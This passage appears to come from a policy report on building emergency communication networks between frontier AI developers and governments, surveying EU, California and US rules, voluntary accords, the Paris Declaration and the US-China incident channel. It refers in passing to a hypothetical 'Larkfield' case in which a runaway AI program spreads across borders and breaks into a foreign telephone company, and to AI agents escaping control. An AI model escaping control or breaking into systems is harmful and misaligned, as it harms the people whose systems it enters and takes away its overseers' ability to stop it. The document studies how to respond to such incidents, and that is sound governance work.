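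The European rules come closer to what a crisis network needs in two respects. Under the code of practice, a developer's reporting deadline can start when it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed to the harm, so it can't wait for proof. And the European Commission, which receives the reports, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After the first report, the developer has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Four weeks between updates is reasonable for an investigation but far too long during an outbreak. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and developers that haven't signed it have no fixed deadlines, only the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

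In all three jurisdictions, the law requires companies to send some form of written report to a designated recipient when certain events occur. None of the rules in the table requires both sides to staff a contact desk around the clock, have a way to verify callers, or hold joint drills. The rules also don't require agencies to report to companies, so an agency that finds a stolen model on a foreign server has no duty under them to warn the company that built it.

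### Bills in Congress

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate column. They report that two bills that would address this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled. If the bills have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

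A federal duty could replace the state ones fairly easily. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's reporting requirements if its standards are at least as strict, even if developers then report only to the federal government. Davis Polk describes a similar provision in New York. This would help in an emergency because a developer would have one place to report to instead of several.

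The same provision offers a route that doesn't depend on Congress. A developer violates California law if it chooses to follow an approved federal guidance document and then fails to meet its terms. A federal agency could therefore publish voluntary guidance on emergency contact, and California could in effect enforce it against every developer that opted in. But the guidance would have to be about reporting critical safety incidents, and developers could choose to keep the ordinary 15-day deadline instead.

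Political support is hard to judge. In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A duty to make a phone call is a small demand compared with a ban, and it leaves developers free to build what they like. It might pass for that reason, or fail because neither side cares enough about it.

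### Voluntary agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback on safety. Britain's institute has also tested unreleased models, and both companies have signed memoranda with the British government. The announcements of these agreements covered testing and research but described no emergency line. Engineers who test a model together presumably have each other's phone numbers, and someone would probably use them in an emergency. This informal link is valuable, but it depends on the same people still being in their jobs and reachable at the time.

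The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers information sharing between developers. Its public terms concern what members may share and how recipients may use it. They make it easier for Larkfield to send a rival the signature of its runaway program, but no published rule requires the rival's security staff to read the message before Monday.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Lee and Hedlin point out that the companies promise to find and fix safety problems but don't have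 to notify regulators, and that the accord sets no reporting deadlines.

An auditor could help a crisis network by checking that a company's emergency contacts work. But auditors usually examine how well controls have operated over months, so they are not suited to responding when an AI agent escapes. The accord's main advantage is that its members include Google, Meta and xAI, which are missing from the most relevant international declaration.

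The administration's Super Intelligence Force may matter more than the accord. Lee and Hedlin report that this group is developing ways for companies to report security breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government. The group is not a regulator, so another body would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. But if the administration wanted a staffed desk, the group could set one up and publish its number without waiting for a rule.

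### Two international declarations

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, and the list stayed open for others to join. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent.

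The Call is not binding and contains no commitment to a communications network. Its signatories ask governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", which could mean anything from urgent alerts to annual reports. They also want UN member states to explore an institution that could convene governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds. This could prompt talks before harm occurs, but UN members are unlikely to meet within a couple of days.

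Companies and governments signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which came out of a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements for responding to incidents, including those in cybersecurity.

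The Declaration's signatories see value in sharing timely information about cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so it includes warnings that come too early for SB 53 to cover. They mention all three links of a network: between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who raise concerns about systemic risks, and developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

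The Declaration's wording on the network itself is more cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be, which a government could do through discussion alone. The Declaration names no contact desk and sets no date. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Declaration lacked enforcement power, and that it contains no shared limits on risk.

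Sources differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. A rapid alert system among the signatories would therefore connect OpenAI and Anthropic to the British, French and Japanese governments, but not to the US government.

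### The US–China channel

Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council used nearly the same words a day later, with "AI" in place of "SI". The two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in these statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

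The missing definition of "incident" is a more serious problem than the difference between "SI" and "AI", which is probably just a matter of names. The passages that both governments published on the channel do not cover which events would justify a message, who would send it or how soon, or what the recipient should do. If an American model broke into a Chinese telephone company, as in the Larkfield case, officials in each capital would have to work out for themselves whether they had agreed to discuss such an event.

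Six weeks later the channel had still not been set up. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had agreed to create a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He expected Trump and Xi to advance the wider dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, and hoped it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

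The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI rather than the channel. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten understanding about military decisions gives the staff of a night desk no instructions to follow, and the two sides may remember it differently. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would give them another chance to put the channel into operation.

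Even a working line might carry little useful information. Lee and Hedlin argue that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently gets the necessary information from its own companies. The United States has no reporting law. China's internet regulator has recently required security tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control, and the government has broad authority over technology companies. But several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and China has no central institute like the American or British one for testing frontier models. Before a crisis, the US government needs to know which of these Chinese bodies will answer a call and whether that body can reach the others.

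Karson and Koh would open a channel without waiting for better domestic reporting. The two views are compatible if the channel starts with incidents that both governments can see. A program that spreads across borders leaves traces in both countries, so the governments can discuss it even if no company has filed a report. Dangerous capabilities in a company's unreleased model leave no such traces, so its government can't use the channel to warn the other until the company reports them.

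### Legal and commercial obstacles

Companies' lawyers will first ask whether an alert can be used as evidence against the company. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it grants no immunity from lawsuits, and a victim can still demand the underlying facts in court. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception should protect a duty officer who honestly reports ten compromised servers when there are thirty.

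American aviation has a useful model for stronger protection. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it. Accidents and crimes fall outside the system, so the authorities can still investigate serious cases. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a breach that a developer reported within hours. It shouldn't stop victims from claiming compensation, because they had no part in the decision to report.

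Competition law is a bigger problem when rivals discuss what to do next than when they share only technical facts, such as the signature of a malicious program, which don't help them fix prices. If four developers agree on a call to stop offering a product for a month, they have agreed to limit supply, even if they have good safety reasons. The safest arrangement is for a government official to join the call and make any request to each company separately. Lawyers could write the standard terms beforehand, as the Frontier Model Forum's lawyers did for its agreement.

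Cybersecurity already has a law that deals with both problems. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared technical signs of an attack in the permitted way, and limited how regulators could use that information. It would fit the Larkfield program well, but would be much less suitable if a developer found that its model could help design a pathogen, because that isn't evidence of a cyberattack. The law's protection has also been temporary. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for only months at a time, so lawyers could not be sure that the next year's reports would be protected.

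Secrecy limits what developers and governments can tell each other. Developers fear that an agency will pass on their trade secrets. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" that risk before forwarding a report, but still lets them forward it. Governments may learn of a theft from an intelligence source and be unable to tell the engineers who could stop it, because those engineers have no security clearance. Each developer could keep a few cleared employees on call, and agencies could prepare short versions of their warnings that leave out how they know. A warning such as "disconnect this server now" reveals little and may be enough.

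US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Disclosure could alert an attacker or start a panic while responders are still working. The attorney general can allow a delay, initially of up to 30 days, if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, so a crisis network should include someone who can reach the Justice Department quickly. People on a confidential call also learn information that could move share prices. Recording who took part and banning them from trading until the news is public would remove most of the risk of insider trading.

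The shortage of technical staff in government is the obstacle that money could most easily remove. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI, now known as CAISSI, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. The comparison is a little unfair because the British institute also tests American models, but Britain has still invested more in people who can understand a developer's alert. Under the White House accord, the companies seem likely to do most of the safety testing themselves, and it is unclear whether any federal agency would have enough computing power to check the results.

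Understaffing makes the last obstacle worse. Some national-security practitioners already fear that government's dependence on companies lets those companies shape policy, and a crisis network would also give them a private line to senior officials. A developer could use an alarming but unverifiable alert to win a contract or have a competitor's model switched off. The government could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by separating the officials who answer the emergency line from those who write rules and award contracts, and by logging every call for an outside body to review later. Employees also need a way to contradict their employer. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic safety risks when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and it lets them use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. That hotline is the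 closest thing in these laws to a phone number anyone can call, though it is meant for exposing wrongdoing.

### How much of a network exists

At least one government and one frontier developer have probably already exchanged emergency contacts, which would meet the easiest definition of adoption. The British and American institutes work so closely with OpenAI and Anthropic that it would be strange if nobody had an emergency number to call. But neither side has published such an arrangement, so a forecaster would struggle to prove that one exists.

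Triggers are the most developed part of the network. The laws define them in some detail, though most of California's take effect too late. Report forms exist, and confidentiality is partly protected. The authority to act is strongest in the EU and weakest in California, where the office that receives a report can only review it and pass it on.

Arrangements for fast conversation are much less advanced. Many governments have cybersecurity centres that work around the clock, including one at Services Australia, but none of the laws and agreements above directs developers to call these centres about AI emergencies. The published texts also do not provide for authenticated calls or regular joint drills, or require companies or officials to repeat CISA's two tabletop exercises.

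A stricter definition would require contacts that answer at any hour, written triggers for a call, members in at least two countries and a joint drill. No existing arrangement is publicly known to meet it. The signatories of the Paris Declaration come closest, because they include several governments and two of the leading developers, and have agreed in principle on what kind of information to share. To form a basic network, the nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list would each need to name a duty desk, agree on a short list of events that require a call, and take part in a weekend test. The Declaration doesn't oblige them to do this, but they could start without a new law.
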